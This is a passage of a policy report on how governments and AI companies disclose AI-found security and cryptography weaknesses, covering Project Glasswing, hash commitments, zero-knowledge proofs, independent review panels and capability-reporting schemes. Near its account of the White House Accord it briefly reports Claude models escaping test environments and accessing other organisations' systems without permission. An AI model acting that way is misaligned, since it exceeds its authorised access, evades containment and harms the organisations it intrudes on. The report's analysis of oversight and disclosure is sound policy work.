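| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | A call with the records company's engineers |
| TLP:AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients | The product's name and a temporary workaround |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Advice for all hospital security staff |
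| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The public notice |

The labels are requests, and nothing technical stops a recipient from forwarding a message. The main penalty is that the sender may stop sharing with anyone who breaks the rules. This system works better in small groups. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a notice, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 20 recipients and 95% with 300.

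When an agency briefs a sector's security chiefs, there are fewer documents to forward, and the chiefs can question the officials and judge their answers. But colleagues elsewhere have to rely on the chiefs' account, and organizations that weren't invited, such as a clinic, get no information from the briefing.

Outsiders may also hear a distorted version. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic privately shared draft papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of the main post-quantum standards. The papers came out two weeks later. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, rumours grew in the meantime to include false claims that someone had broken RSA. One cryptographer posted that he had seen a "very significant" result, but that it did not concern RSA. A few people also knew by then about the separate discoveries behind the December notices,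 and some of the rumours may have started there.

### Lending the capability to defenders

A company can also let defenders use a dangerous model before anyone else. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Through Project Glasswing, eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, could use it to search their own systems for flaws. More than 40 additional organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

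Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that had already been patched, one of which had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave technical details of some patched flaws. They withheld details of the unpatched ones, which made up more than 99% of the total.

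Readers therefore had to take most of the claim on trust, and part of it was extrapolated from 198 reports that outside contractors had checked by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of those reports. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged they could not be certain the unchecked flaws were as serious.

Critics suspected that Anthropic's claims about its model were marketing. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* noted that AI companies' ominous statements about their own work can look like a strange form of hype. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the 244-page system card, which describes the model's tests, gave no count of unknown flaws. A critic quoted by Mashable said that withholding the model helped Anthropic's "safety first" image and made it harder for experts to check the claims. Newport,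 in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, wanted people to discount AI companies' claims almost entirely until they had been independently verified.

Others thought the restriction was justified. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that Glasswing was "really necessary" because in about six months open-weight models would match the best closed ones at finding bugs. The software developer Simon Willison also thought it sounded necessary.

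Later evidence supports Anthropic's claim that the flaws were real. Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws that the model helped find in Firefox. AISI ran its own tests of the model and called it "a step up" from earlier ones, in an evaluation that OODA Loop quotes. By 2 November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models and confirmed 94.2% of them, according to a dashboard from Anthropic (2026).

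The dashboard is less conclusive than that percentage suggests. Anthropic hired the firms, and it had reported 3,225 of the 5,087 flaws to software maintainers without the firms' check. Maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087, about one in eight. The totals also combine flaws of different severities found by different models, so they can't confirm the exact claim made in April.

The announcement was probably both good marketing and largely true. A commercial motive is a good reason to check a claim, but not to assume it is false. Anthropic could have drawn less attention to what models can do by recruiting its partners quietly, but software makers outside the programme would have had less reason to prepare.

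Unequal access is harder to justify. In an essay for the Aspen Institute's Aspen Digital programme, four Comcast employees argue that when AI companies decide privately who gets early access, they leave gaps because none of them knows all the technology that critical services use. Firms with access can also gain an advantage over competitors without it. The employees call for public rules on who is eligible, what participants must do, how access expands, who coordinates it and who sets the terms. Comcast runs critical infrastructure and might benefit from such rules. Still, the hospital case illustrates the problem, since an AI company would be unlikely to choose a medical records company with no customers outside healthcare as a launch partner.

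Anthropic has since widened access. In June it added about 150 organisations, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. In October it moved members into a programme with three access levels, which qualifying security professionals can apply to join. Each expansion reaches more defenders but also gives attackers more accounts to steal.

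### Publishing a fingerprint first

Someone with a secret report can commit to its contents by publishing its hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. The same file always produces the same string, and with a good hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or create a different file that matches it. When the author later releases the report, anyone can compute its hash and check it against the published one.

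A toy version fits on paper. Number the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26 and start with a total of zero. For each letter of the secret word, multiply the total by 7, add the letter's number, and keep only the last three digits. For LOGIN, the totals are:

12 → 99 → 700 → 909 → 377

Suppose the agency publishes 377 in March. In June it reveals that its secret report located the flaw in the LOGIN page, and anyone can repeat the sum on that word and get 377. If attackers had broken in through the printing system by then, the agency could not falsely claim to have predicted it, because PRINT gives 149.

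The toy function has only a thousand possible results, so a cheat could easily prepare two words with the same hash. A real function makes that infeasible, but anyone who suspects a few words can still hash each one and see which matches. If the NSA had published a hash of only the weak algorithm's name, readers could have tried every likely name in seconds. To prevent this, an author adds a long random string to the report before hashing it and reveals the string with the report.

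Carlini and colleagues published hashes of reports on unpatched flaws in April and promised to release each report within 90 plus 45 days of telling the software's maker. By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger held 7,349 entries. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each entry starts with only a hash and a date. The severity is added once the maintainer has received the report, and the project's name is added only when the disclosure period ends.

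A hash commitment proves that a document existed when the hash was published and hasn't changed since, but not that the document is true or has any content. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that their files "could be empty". The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so a sceptic should rely on the earliest independent copy of the page.

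A forecaster could also cheat by committing to a hundred different predictions and revealing only the one that came true. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash from the ledger and by marking withdrawn entries, so readers can count the reports it has not released. In November it lowered its total of reported flaws after finding that many were duplicates.

A hash of an unreleased report is almost no help to a hospital deciding what to do today, because the hospital can't check anything until the report comes out. The hash does make exaggeration riskier for the author, who will have to release the report or explain why it hasn't been released. Most of the benefit comes when a source that has kept its promises issues another warning.

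### Proving a result without the method

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. In a standard illustration, Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. She does not want to tell him which is red. Ben hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

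Google used a computerised form of this idea in March 2026. Babbush and Neven (2026) estimated in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, its basic hardware units, could break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography in a few minutes. The earlier estimate was about 20 times as many qubits. They had consulted the US government, and they withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of operations the computer would run.

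*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Google, 2026) argues that withholding the circuits is responsible because the weakness is so hard to fix. It also acknowledges that estimates without supporting data can look unscientific. Cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence, so an unfounded estimate could itself do damage.

The proof works in three steps.

1. Google wrote a public program that tests a circuit on 9,024 random inputs and counts the operations and qubits it needs.
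2. Google ran the program on its secret circuit and produced a proof that the circuit had passed within stated limits.
3. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

The proof covers one crucial part of the attack, the addition of two points on the elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses. It doesn't establish that half a million physical qubits would be enough, because that figure also depends on assumptions about future hardware. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography firm, considered the method a reasonable response to a disclosure problem with "no good precedent".

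About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits used bugs in Google's program to forge a proof of an even better circuit, one that supposedly used none of the most resource-intensive operations (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). Google's checking software accepted the forgery. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. But readers of such a proof have to trust the software that made it instead of trusting scientists, and few hospital managers could judge either.

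The secret itself lasted about two months. On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits with similar costs. Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that Schrottenloher had worked out the key ideas from Google's earlier papers. Gidney gives three reasons to expect similar failures:

- Announcing a secret solution attracts many more people to the problem.
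- Knowing that a solution exists can make it much easier to find.
- The proof tells criminals and spies whom to threaten for the method.

He concludes, "We should just publish openly." His first two reasons describe attention and idea hazards. Two months of secrecy may still have been worth something, but attackers gained little when it ended because no existing quantum computer could run the circuits. A secret with fewer published clues might last longer. Defenders got the estimate they needed for planning whether or not the circuits were public.

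This kind of proof works only for claims a computer can check, which rules out many claims about AI-enabled attack capability. An agency could in principle prove that it has an input that breaks the hospital records system, although it would have to name the system. It could not prove this way that criminals are using ARTEX, or that a model rather than a person found the flaw.

A zero-knowledge proof would work better for some cryptographic claims. Suppose someone independent had set a puzzle for each widely used algorithm that could be solved only by breaking that algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI could then have proved that they had solved at least one puzzle, which would have confirmed a serious weakness without revealing which algorithm had it. But this would have worked only if they had the resources to carry out the attack, and they have not published enough for outsiders to know whether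 they did.

### Letting outsiders judge

An independent panel can examine evidence that no computer can check. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) consists of 21 cryptographers from universities and companies who serve in a personal capacity. It assesses new attacks and advises on how to disclose them. It published its first statement, on Anthropic's lattice results, on 30 November 2026, the day Anthropic released the papers in full.

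A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. The lattices behind NIST's standards have extra algebraic structure, which makes the encryption more efficient but may also help attackers. An internal Claude model discovered a quantum attack that uses this structure. As the lattices grow, the attack requires much less additional work than experts had expected. Three companion papers strengthened the case for other lattice systems, and Anthropic supplied versions of its proofs that a computer can check.

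The attack is still useless against the current standards. To illustrate with invented formulas, suppose the old attack takes 2^n steps on a lattice whose structured parts have size *n*, and the new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²). The new attack is faster once *n* exceeds about 2,600. But NIST's standards fix *n* at 256, where the old attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one takes 2^1280. Designers who want more security add more parts without changing *n*.

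CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) described the actual amount of computation required as "galactic". Attacking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The panel expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether the improvements would ever threaten real systems. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they could support, and combine methods that rest on different mathematics. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) also concluded that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

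The panel's reassurance was more useful than Anthropic's alone would have been, because the panel's members put their names to it and included unwelcome news. Readers could also compare the verdict with the papers.

However, the review itself caused some alarm. The panel announced its existence the day before its statement, while rumours were already circulating, and Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that this led to more speculation. Anyone who saw 21 eminent cryptographers promise a "forthcoming statement" could reasonably have expected very bad news. An organiser can avoid this by setting up a standing panel before there is anything to review.

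The panel's independence also needs protecting. Kanchwala's report on its launch was headlined *'Not An Anthropic Group'*, a direct response to the suspicion that the panel was tied to Anthropic. The panel can still assess only what AI companies choose to show it. It asked them to also share failed attempts, including which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each attempt. Otherwise, a company could submit only the findings that suited it.

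The lattice review was an easy test because the attack was impractical and Anthropic could publish everything. A panel that reviewed the undisclosed weaknesses would need more trust from readers, who could not check its verdict against the evidence.

### What an agency could use

The remedies reduce different hazards, and some make others worse.

| Remedy | Hazard it reduces | Hazard that remains or grows |
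|---|---|---|
| Restricted circulation | Data, idea and attention, until there is a leak | Attention, if a leak makes the information look more valuable |
| Early access for defenders | Data, because makers can repair flaws before publication | Idea and attention, if the company announces the programme |
| Hash commitment | Data | Attention, and signalling if the number of hashes reveals the size of a stockpile |
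| Zero-knowledge proof | Data | Idea, because attackers learn for certain that a method exists |
| Independent review | Data | Signalling, if people learn that a review is under way |

Restricting who sees a disclosure is the only way to keep the idea for an attack from attackers, because public evidence that convinces hospitals a threat is real will also convince criminals. This matters most when attackers cannot easily test the claim themselves, as is also the case when an agency confirms a rumour.

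Agencies already use Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels and sector briefings, and they know many of the organisations that need to hear from them. They have less control over who gets early access to a model, because the AI company owns it. An agency could ask the company to include makers of hospital software, or it could search for flaws with the model and report those it finds.

Making a hash commitment would take an agency almost no effort, but the agency might never be able to publish the report behind it. Hash commitments would be especially useful for flaws that an agency keeps secret for intelligence work. If the NSA published a hash of its report on each flaw when it decided to keep it, releasing the report later would show how long the agency had known about the flaw. The public record of the equities process lacks this information. To avoid revealing the size of its stockpile,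 the NSA could instead give the hashes to a congressional committee, and GCHQ could give its own to IPCO.

Zero-knowledge proofs would rarely help, because an agency's evidence often comes from victims, informants and intercepted messages, which people have to judge. Independent review is therefore the best substitute for publishing the evidence. The reviewers might need security clearance, and the agency would have to let them say publicly if they were unconvinced. Otherwise, a hospital would learn little from their support. For a warning about the hospital records system, a few respected heads of hospital security might be better reviewers than famous cryptographers, because their colleagues could call them and ask whether they had switched off their own systems.

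## Reporting AI capability to governments and publishing the results

An agency can disclose only what it knows. In the hospital case, no incident has occurred yet, and the model's developer would probably learn of the danger first. The agency would therefore depend on capability reporting, in which AI developers or evaluators tell a government what a model can do.

### A clearing house for capabilities

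The most detailed plan adapts coordinated vulnerability disclosure. In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) asked the US Congress to set up a reporting system for "dual-use" capabilities, which threaten public safety or national security but may also be useful for defence. The hospital case would go through it roughly as follows.

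1. A finder discovers that the model can break into records systems. The finder could be the developer's own staff, a government tester, a contractor or an independent researcher.
2. The finder reports the test results to a coordinator, a new office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Developers of the most advanced models must report, and anyone else may.
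3. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and decides who needs which parts of it.
4. The report goes to defenders, in this case a working group of agencies, companies and outside experts under a lead agency that knows the subject. They check the finding and plan a response. If hundreds or thousands of lives are at risk, the president and the National Security Council take over.

The developer could restrict access to the model while the group works, and officials could ask the developer to let the records company search its own software with the model first.

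Kraprayoon and colleagues estimated that the office would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That is 7 to 67 reports per employee, which seems manageable if the working groups do the slow work of checking them. The number of reports depends on the government's reporting threshold. If it is vague, cautious companies will report everything and others will report nothing, so Kraprayoon and colleagues want NIST and the industry to agree on a standard form and clearer thresholds.

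Companies have reasons to keep quiet, including fear of losing trade secrets and attracting regulators. The plan would reassure them partly through written agreements that require agencies to keep reports confidential and not use them in antitrust cases. A collection of such reports would still attract spies, a concern critics have also raised about Europe's reporting rules for software flaws. But a thief would gain less from a description of what a model can do than from a list of unpatched flaws. The coordinator could reduce the risk further by omitting any flaws the model found from the capability report and sending them separately to the software's maker.

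The plan is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before the public finds out. A government that adopted it would need to add a date for telling the public, as in ordinary coordinated disclosure, or the coordinator could withhold reports indefinitely.

The plan's legal basis was an order by President Biden that already required some developers to report test results. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn it, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). That left voluntary reporting, which is least effective for the companies with the most to hide.

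### Earlier reports, and reports in both directions

A developer that reports only a finished capability may leave defenders with very little time. *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), by the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, proposes that developers also report precursors, the skills without which the dangerous action would be impossible. For example, a model can't break into a hospital's computer network unaided unless it can keep to a long plan. Developers would tell a government AI institute about each precursor as soon as they identified it, before releasing the model. The institutes would alert one another and would handle reports more strictly as models approached agreed "red lines", classifying the reports if necessary.

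Early reports will produce more false alarms, because many models that acquire a precursor will never become dangerous. But a false alarm does little damage while it stays private. Suppose nine out of ten early reports come to nothing and each takes an official a week to examine. For every ten reports, the government loses nine weeks of staff time, but the tenth may give several hundred hospitals a few extra months to prepare. If the government published every early report, hospitals might spend millions of dollars on threats that never arrived. Early reporting therefore works best when the threshold for telling the government is much lower than the threshold for telling the public.

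In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) is more concerned about what companies get in return. Hersman, who used to run the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, was writing after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June 2026. Anthropic disputed the reason, and restored access on 30 June after the two sides reached an agreement. Hersman thinks that both sides improvised the rules and that trust suffered.

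Hersman proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center", where cleared staff from companies and government would share classified information. Companies would report capability findings and suspicious behaviour by users, and intelligence agencies would tell them what hostile groups were trying to do. The government could not use a company's reports to punish it, and companies would not hand over proprietary information or logs that identify users. Hersman also points out that sending certain findings to the wrong person can break export control law, so a company's lawyers may advise it to say nothing. A formal centre could settle who is allowed to receive which findings.

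| | Kraprayoon and colleagues | Apollo Research | Hersman |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company reports | A dangerous capability | The skills that lead to one | Capability findings and signs of misuse |
| Who receives the report | An office in the Commerce Department | Government AI institutes | A classified centre that companies help to govern |
| How the plan protects the report | Confidentiality agreements | Stricter handling as the danger grows | Security clearances and a ban on punitive use |

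The hospital's security team would have no clearance, so the centre could help it only by producing a summary with the secret parts removed, which intelligence officers call a tear-line version. Hersman's plan includes these summaries. She would also keep the centre out of foreign intelligence collection, while drawing on the NSA's and CIA's expertise. That separation would be hard to maintain if its staff later returned to agencies that break into networks.

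Her centre would start with biological threats, because cybersecurity already has better channels for sharing information. Those channels are better for information about attacks and flaws, but much less so for information about what an unreleased model can do.

### What the rules require now

Most existing duties concern incidents. The main rules and commitments compare as follows.

| | Incidents | Capability | What becomes public |
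|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | To the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Summaries of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, normally every three months | Safety frameworks, a summary of risk assessments for new models, and yearly anonymised information on incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | To the state within 72 hours | Mainly through published safety frameworks | Safety frameworks |
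| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | To the EU's AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | A full report on the model's risks, normally by its release | Summaries, where they are needed to manage the risks |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No duty to tell the government | Companies monitor it internally | No duty to publish |

The two state laws put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's has been in force since January 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A model that could shut down several hundred hospitals by itself might qualify, but one that helped a criminal gang work ten times faster, with a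 person directing each stage, would probably fall outside that part of the definition, although it might do just as much harm.

The reports also go to an emergency services office, whose staff would have to recognise that a finding matters to computer security and pass it on. The law allows the office to share incident reports with the federal government but doesn't require it to.

The European code comes closest to a duty to report capability. "Cyber offence" is one of four risks that its signatories must always assess, and they send the results to the AI Office even if nothing has gone wrong. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes the underlying duties on non-signatories too. The main problem in the hospital case is timing, because the records company has no head start if the AI Office learns of the capability when the model goes on sale. The public summary can also leave out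 anything that would weaken the developer's safeguards.

President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies should monitor their models' capabilities, including in cybersecurity, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the controls, and report to an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. A board may well inform the NSA after reading such a report, but the accord leaves that decision to the board.

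Incident reports sometimes also show outsiders some of what a model can do. For example, Mascellino mentions four cases in which Claude models escaped test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, along with similar disclosures by OpenAI and Meta. An agency that receives incident reports should therefore check them for evidence of capabilities. It would still miss a model that had behaved perfectly in the laboratory but would be dangerous in a criminal's hands.

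Under the rules in the table, nobody would have to tell an American cybersecurity agency about the hospital capability before the model's release. The agency would probably hear about it through voluntary testing, which is also how Britain's AISI gets early access to most models.

### What Britain's evaluators publish

AISI has shown that a government can publish a lot about dangerous capabilities without giving instructions. In April 2026 it published its evaluation of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just declined to make generally available. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system to find hidden text. On expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

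The other main test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, which involved industrial control equipment.

AISI also published the main reasons for caution. The simulated network had no staff defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Because AISI gave the number of attempts, readers can work out some of the uncertainty. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The test showed that the model could carry out the whole attack, but gave only a rough estimate of how reliably it could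 do so.

The step counts are the kind of early measurement Apollo Research wants. Anyone following the averages could have seen models getting further into the network before one reached the end. An agency could agree in advance to brief hospitals privately when a model passed, say, half the steps.

AISI mostly withholds the details of its tests. In 2024 it said that it keeps its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the results, and that it publishes only some results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. If developers knew the exact challenges, they could train a model to score well on them without the general skill being tested, so the reason for keeping the methods confidential has little to do with attackers. In May 2024 AISI also withheld the names of the five models it had tested, calling them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. By 2026 it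 was naming the models it tested, which makes the results far more useful to anyone deciding which model to worry about.

An attacker could learn from the Mythos Preview evaluation that models can now carry out long attacks unaided, and which model does it best. But few attackers could use that model, and Anthropic had already announced its abilities. The evaluation gave defenders, such as a hospital's security chief, evidence for Anthropic's claims from an organization that wasn't selling the model. On the scale of five levels of detail, AISI published the class of attack and evidence that it was real, without naming any product at risk.

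### Secret tests in the United States

American evaluators used to publish in much the same way. In December 2024 the US government's AI institute and its British counterpart reported joint tests of OpenAI's o1 model, which solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best other model they tested. The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within the Commerce Department. In September 2025 it published a long comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which also included cyber tests. The American models did better, so the government had an obvious interest in publishing the comparison.

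In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. But an executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the NSA, an intelligence agency, the leading role in judging cyber capabilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified set of tests and lets the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and nobody has to publish anything. The order also rules out any compulsory licence for new models.

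The order gives no reason for classifying the tests, but there are two likely ones. One is AISI's worry that developers would train their models to pass. The other is that a list of the attacks the NSA tests for would show rivals which ones it fears or uses. Ropes & Gray points out that, because the tests are classified, developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold. The public also can't comment on the criteria, although it normally can when a federal agency sets a standard.

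Neither reason explains why the administration has also withheld the framework for the voluntary scheme. The framework was finished by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not reveal its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that outsiders do not know which models it covers, what the thresholds are, or which "trusted partners" get early access. The NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies either, although the agency wants access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

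That month 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked the president to release the White House AI framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may have to stay secret. It objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to powerful models, and says that rules known only to the largest AI companies would put smaller ones at a disadvantage.

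Their case is strong for the procedural parts. A maker of hospital software could use the rules for choosing trusted partners to see whether it could apply, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from them. The order names rural hospitals among the organisations that CISA should help obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A hospital can't plan for that help without knowing what the models are or who qualifies.

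People briefed on the framework told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. It leaves out open models, which attackers can use without anyone's permission. Testing closed models could still warn the government of what open models will later be able to do. With AISI's estimated gap of four to seven months between closed and open models, plus the 30 days of early access, officials might know of a capability five to eight months before an open model had it. But they would have no agreed way to test an open model before its release, after which its developer can no longer withhold it.

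### Security clearances and a first look

The NSA is reportedly considering going beyond voluntary reports to control some of the research itself. On 6 December 2026 Reuters, in a story available as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), described three proposals from two unnamed sources:

- people in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work;
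- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms;
- the NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result.

The NSA had shared the proposals with AI companies. Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

The sources also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been waiting since October, and Google's work had largely stopped in November. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) instead dates the order to the week of the NSA's public warning, which doesn't fit a pause that began in October unless the NSA asked more than once. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) adds that nobody had reported Google's pause before.

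On a podcast broadcast the same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies do it and who sees the results. A good argument for this view is that encryption protects banks, hospitals and military systems, and a company can't judge how a disclosure would affect secrets it has never seen.

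That argument supports the first look better than the other two proposals. Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported their December findings to the government without being required to, so a reporting duty would mainly affect less cooperative companies. But it matters who receives the report. Wheatley quotes Soghoian's complaint that outsiders can't tell whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge at the NSA. An agency that learns of a weakness first can exploit it before others do, as the NSA did for years with EternalBlue. The government could reduce that advantage by requiring companies to send each report to NIST and CISA on the day they send it to the NSA. Neither agency spies abroad, and both would then know how long the NSA had kept quiet about a weakness.

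Requiring security clearances would do more damage. The government often requires them for secret work that companies do on its behalf, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. AI companies employ cryptographers from many countries, and one of Reuters' sources said some non-Americans might lose access to their own discoveries. A company would have to seek exemptions or use a smaller team, which might have fewer people able to tell a real weakness from a mistaken proof.

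Soghoian's main objection is that foreign companies will do whatever research the Americans can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One source said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind in general ability. If both figures also applied to code-breaking, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the American lead. A Chinese laboratory with an equally good model would still have to choose the right problem and recognise a result, though the December notices may have helped it choose the problem.

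Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. OpenAI was therefore defending the research while its chief executive was defending the government's right to control it. The two positions are compatible if the government decides who sees the results and the research continues, but the companies have reportedly stopped the research.

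A short pause can be reasonable while officials decide how to handle what the models have already found. It also prevents some leaks, because it leaves fewer discoveries to steal. By the harm formula, a long pause has a more serious drawback because it also slows defenders, who don't find out which other algorithms need replacing. It slows attackers only if they would have learned from the American laboratories, by theft or from publications. If foreign governments can make the discoveries themselves, the harm from slowing defenders will probably outweigh the benefit of slowing attackers.

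The proposal to limit commercial users is partly in place. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The same safeguards may also block an engineer checking the encryption in a hospital's records system. A scheme for verified professionals, like the one Anthropic runs for finding software flaws, would reduce that problem.

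### The voluntary review of 1981

The NSA has asked in the past to see research before it is published. In the late 1970s, university researchers began to publish important work on cryptography, until then largely a government subject. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, warned publicly that some of it could damage national security. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, brought the two sides together in a study group, which in February 1981 recommended a trial of voluntary review by the NSA before publication.

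Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA at about the time they submitted them to a journal. The NSA could ask for changes or for a paper to be held back, and would explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. If an author disagreed, an advisory committee could review the dispute, but the author remained free to publish. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought the restraints unnecessary. In 1978 the government had imposed a secrecy order on his own patent application for an encryption device, then withdrawn it after protests.

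A government request not to publish can carry a lot of weight when the author's employer does business with the government. In 1989, Xerox, a large government contractor, sent the NSA a paper for review in which its cryptographer Ralph Merkle described new ciphers. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish the paper, and Xerox agreed. Within months, a reviewer passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. The paper offered new ways to protect data, so the NSA had been trying to delay a defensive tool.

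The AI companies' position is more like Xerox's than a professor's. They want government contracts, and in June they saw the government take Anthropic's models off the market. They may therefore comply with a request from the NSA even without a legal requirement. Three companies are also easier to persuade than hundreds of academics, so the NSA could probably control American research of this kind more tightly than it did in the 1980s.

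The proposed rules would also apply much earlier in the research. The 1981 reviewers saw finished papers, and the authors kept the final decision on publication. A clearance requirement determines who may begin the work, so it could leave some weaknesses undiscovered. A modern version of the 1981 scheme could instead give the NSA, NIST and CISA a fixed period to comment on a finished result before publication. Anthropic's lattice papers would have fitted this scheme easily, since the company had shown drafts to outside cryptographers two weeks before releasing them. Two weeks would have been far too short for the weaknesses behind the December notices, so the agencies and companies would have had to negotiate a longer delay with an agreed end.
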